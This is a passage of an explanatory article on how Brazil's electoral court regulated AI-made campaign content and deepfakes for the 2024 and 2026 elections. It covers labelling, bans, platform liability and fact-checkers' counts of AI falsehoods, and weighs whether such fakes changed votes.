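The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732*, approved on 27 February 2024, introduced a labelling duty for campaign advertisements. If AI created or altered the images or sounds, whoever is responsible for the advertisement must say so clearly and name the technology. Audio advertisements must open with this notice. Still images need a visible mark and a mention in the audio description, and videos need all three. The court exempted logos and similar graphics, adjustments to picture or sound quality, and the familiar montages that place a candidate and a supporter in one photograph.

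The court banned synthetic audio and video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate, even if it is labelled and the person has given permission. Read literally, the ban would stop a candidate who had lost her voice from using a clone of it to deliver her own speech. It also covers dead and fictitious people, so the court's definition of "deep fake" is broader than the usual one.

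Another rule bans fabricated or manipulated content that spreads plainly false or out-of-context facts and could damage the balance of the race or the integrity of the election. The rule does not mention AI, so it can also apply to shallowfakes, which may include the *Jornal Nacional* clips of 2022.

Breaking either ban counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media. The candidate can lose their registration or, if elected, their seat. A judge can also impose a fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000 under Brazil's 1997 elections law. The rules also apply to political content before the official campaign. *Construindo Consensos* (2024), a technical note from the Brasília law school IDP, warned that generative AI had raised the risk of disinformation both before and during the campaign.

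In one early case, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza posted a TikTok video with an image and voice altered by AI. According to Election Judgments, a database of court rulings, the TSE treated the deepfake ban as "objective" and held that a fine could apply. This fits the precedent a judge cited in July 2026, under which it does not matter whether such a video could mislead anyone. The regional court of Maranhão was more lenient with a crude satirical deepfake that did not explicitly ask people to vote against its target, plainly attack anyone's honour or spread a known falsehood.

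Electoral lawyers writing for the legal publisher Migalhas argued that the 2024 rules treat products of the same technology differently and no longer match what generators can do. The deepfake ban covers audio and video but not still pictures. In their example, a synthetic photograph of a singer embracing a candidate might need only a label, unless a judge found that it spread a damaging falsehood, but a three-second clip of the same embrace would be illegal even with a label.

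The rules also require internet platforms to publish and apply measures against plainly false content that threatens the election, offer a way to report it, and assess in each election year how their services affect the vote. When a platform finds such content or a user reports it, the platform must stop promoting it and block access to it without waiting for a court order. A platform that fails to remove unlabelled AI content immediately during the election period shares legal liability for it.

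### What changed for 2026

The court unanimously revised the rules on 2 March 2026, as Richter (2026) reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*. The changes were part of a package of 14 resolutions for the general election, according to the freedom of expression organisation Artigo 19 (2026).

The best-known change in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) is a ban on publishing, reposting or paying to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labeled. The ban runs from 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it. Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the changes, said the aim was to prevent "unwanted surprises" at the most critical point of the election.

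The court also widened the platforms' liability, which now covers AI content that breaks any of the bans as well as unlabelled content. Once a platform knows a court has ordered a post removed, it must take down identical or substantially equivalent copies without a new order. Platforms must also draw up compliance plans with measurable targets. Companies that offer AI systems may not let those systems recommend candidates, even when a user asks.

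In a companion resolution on electoral offences, the TSE (2026) classified unlawful AI content as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, also as abuse of political and economic power. The same provision applies to false information spread through messaging services to help or harm a candidate.

The advertising rules do not apply to messages that people willingly send one another in private or in restricted groups. A campaign that organised the spread of a deepfake on WhatsApp could still be punished, but the label, the blackout and the deepfake ban do not apply to someone who forwards it to family. Rocha's proposed WhatsApp filter would be most useful in these chats.

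### Where a decision depends on detection

Only some decisions under the rules require anyone to find out whether AI made a recording.

| Question for the judge or platform | What they need to establish | Evidence other than a detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should the post have a label? | AI created or altered content in a campaign advertisement | The campaign's production files |
| Is it a banned deepfake? | Synthetic audio or video shows a person and helps or harms a candidate | An original recording, or testimony from the person shown |
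| Is it a damaging falsehood? | The content is manipulated, its facts are plainly false or out of context, and it could harm the election | Broadcast archives, official figures |
| Is it a copy of a removed post? | The two files are the same or nearly so | A direct comparison of the files |
| Does the blackout apply? | The content is new, synthetic and uses a candidate or public figure | The date of the first known posting |

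People can identify a reversed poll result without a deepfake detector by comparing it with the original. Finding copies is closer to Rocha's older work on tracing where pictures come from. Detectors matter most when there is no original for comparison.

The problem is hardest for platforms because they have to act before any judge does. Most of the posts they screen are genuine, so even a fairly accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. A platform can be liable for a fake it leaves online, so it has a reason to remove doubtful posts too. In some cases the 2026 resolution lets the person who posted the material ask a court to restore it, but they have to show that it was lawful, and the vote may be over by then.

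A person who complains to a court about a video normally has to prove that someone manipulated it. Since 2026, a judge can reverse this burden when the manipulation is excessively hard to prove, but must give reasons. The person responsible for the video then has to show how AI was used, at which stages, and that the information is true.

Reversing the burden of proof seems fair when the video is a campaign's own advertisement, since the campaign should have the files. It is riskier for a leaked recording. Suppose a source who will not come forward sends a local journalist genuine audio of a mayor asking for a bribe, and the journalist posts it. The journalist cannot describe how the recording was made, and a detector that found no sign of manipulation would not prove that the audio is real. A judge can refuse to reverse the burden in such a case, but the resolution has no explicit exception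 for it.

The court also allowed electoral tribunals to sign agreements with universities and other bodies that employ specialists in digital forensics and AI. Recod.ai would fit that description, though no agreement with the laboratory was known by early December 2026. When a candidate could lose a seat, it matters that an expert can explain the evidence to a judge and say how uncertain it is.

### Counting AI falsehoods, 2024 to 2026

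Deepfakes were rare among the falsehoods that fact-checkers examined in the 2024 municipal campaign. In *Imagem roubada*, Anastacio and Tavares (2024) collected 83 election fact-checks that Lupa and Aos Fatos published between 16 August and 6 October, the day of the first round. Four of them, or about 5%, involved deepfakes.

The researchers took every election item from one section of each agency's website. At Aos Fatos, that section also included checks of candidates' own statements. Including these lowers the share of deepfakes, because a false statement in a real speech isn't a deepfake. The sample also depends on what the two agencies chose to check. A deepfake that stayed in private chats in a small town might never have reached them.

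Lupa's annual counts cover all subjects, including health and fraud. Agência Brasil (2026) reported that Lupa checked 39 falsehoods made with AI in 2024, or 4.6% of its checks, and 159 in 2025, or 25%. Acácio gave the 2025 share as 20.4%, but that figure is probably the rise in percentage points (25 minus 4.6).

Older figures from Lupa also support 25%. Slides on the agency's work that Leal (2025) presented in May show 198 checks in the first four months of 2025, a pace of about 600 a year. A share of 25% implies about 640 checks in 2025, which is closer to that pace than the roughly 780 implied by 20.4%. The slides give slightly lower figures for 2024, with 34 AI items among 809 checks, so Lupa may have revised its count later.

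The share overstates the growth somewhat, because Lupa seems to have published fewer checks in 2025 than in 2024. If it had published as many as in 2024, 159 items would have been about 19% of the total. The number of items still rose substantially, and politics accounted for much of the increase. Acácio reported that political items rose from 13 to 71 and scams from 14 to 48. There were no nationwide elections in 2025, so a campaign cannot explain the rise.

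Lupa's VigIA project, the main source for the 2026 campaign, confirmed AI use in 920 posts before the first round, of which 554 (60%) were deepfakes. Caniato (2026), in *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno*, reported that the main targets were the presidential candidates Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son. According to Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026), false endorsements were the most common use of AI in the campaign and drew millions of views.

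The 60% and the 5% from 2024 were measured on different kinds of material, so they cannot show a twelvefold rise. Anastacio and Tavares started with election falsehoods of every kind, while VigIA started with posts that already looked AI-generated. VigIA had also analysed only about half of its collection by then, and the rest could have had a different mix.

Rondônia Dinâmica reported that 29 of the 554 deepfakes, about 5%, came from profiles belonging to candidates or parties. The threat of losing a candidacy is most direct for these candidates and parties. For the other 525, a court would first have to find out who ran the account and whether a campaign was involved, so in practice much of the enforcement is left to the platforms.

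Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026) reported that only 371 of the 920 posts, about 40%, carried a notice that AI had made or altered them. Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) said the electoral rules required the missing notices. But the 40% does not measure compliance, because the duty applies to campaign advertising and some of the posts may have been ordinary users' jokes or opinions. A labelled post may also break the rules, since a deepfake that helps or harms a candidate is illegal even with a label.

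By the eve of the runoff, VigIA's count of AI-made posts had risen by 503, to 1,423, but the increase may include some of the backlog of first-round posts. There is no known separate count of deepfakes in the runoff campaign. The first-round survey cannot show whether the blackout worked either, because the team stopped collecting posts for it on 28 September, three days before the blackout began.

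### The invented voters on TikTok

Some of the most widely viewed AI videos of the campaign showed people who do not exist. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Bortolon, 2026) describes one in which a reporter asks several young people how they will vote for president. They all choose Lula, citing, among other reasons, his humble origins and the hope of better opportunities. In another, an elderly woman says she will vote for Flávio Bolsonaro because Brazil needs real renewal in politics. Videos of this kind had 7.4 million views on TikTok by 24 August.

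These videos are synthetic media but not deepfakes in the usual sense, and a ban limited to depictions of real people would not cover them. The TSE's ban mentions fictitious people, so its wording could allow a judge to apply it to a video that uses invented voters to favour a candidate, provided the judge decided that the video was campaign advertising. The rules give identifiable voters wide freedom to express themselves online, but an anonymous account that posts videos of invented voters has a weaker claim to that freedom.

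Other parts of the rules fit less well. The blackout covers candidates and public figures, so a video of an invented pensioner that doesn't show or quote any of them falls outside it, though the general deepfake ban still applies. The court can order the removal of accounts whose owners do not exist, but only if they repeatedly commit electoral crimes or spread falsehoods that the electoral courts have recognised as such. "I will vote for Lula" is hard to call a false fact, even when the video gives the false impression that a real person said it.

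Invented voters also make fact-checking harder, because there is no original recording to find and no real person to deny having said the words. Unless the account admits using AI or the file carries a watermark, fact-checkers may have to find evidence in the picture and sound. A detector could therefore be more useful here than it would have been for the altered polls of 2022.

### Did any of it change votes?

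None of these figures measures an effect on votes, because the researchers counted posts and fact-checks and did not follow voters. The 7.4 million views could include repeat views, as well as views by children and people abroad. Even if each view came from a different voter, those voters would be only about 5% of an electorate of more than 150 million. To measure an effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see a fake, and check whether their choices changed.

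Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, thinks AI's influence on elections is overstated. In 2023 he, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that more false content does not mean people will see or believe much more of it. Misinformation was already plentiful, and its spread is limited mainly by demand from people inclined to accept it. Better fakes add little when a crude edit or a false caption already works, and changing anyone's vote is difficult even for a professional campaign. Simon and other colleagues made a similar case about elections in 2024.

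Much of the Brazilian evidence fits this argument. Deepfakes were rare in the 2024 fact-checks, even though Anastacio and Tavares cite a survey by the Senate's research institute in which 81% of Brazilians thought false information could greatly affect election results. The altered *Jornal Nacional* polls may not have needed AI. The growth in 2025 and 2026 shows that people were making more AI falsehoods or that fact-checkers were finding more of them, but Simon's argument is about whether such falsehoods persuade anyone.

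The best reply is that a small average effect can still decide a close race, especially if a fake appears too late for anyone to answer it, as Nunes Marques feared. Lula won the 2022 runoff by about 2.1 million votes, so the result would have changed if roughly one voter in 110 had switched from him to Bolsonaro.

That is still a lot of people to persuade. A fake seen by 20 million of Lula's voters would have had to persuade more than 5% of them to switch, and most would already have had firm opinions about both men. The reply is stronger for a city council or a seat in a state assembly, where voters may know little about the candidates and a few hundred votes can matter. Simon's case is more convincing for presidential elections. No deepfake is known to have decided a Brazilian election of any size.

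Trust in true information is at stake as well as votes. The specialist quoted in *IA nas eleições* worried about its loss, which a count of fakes would not detect.
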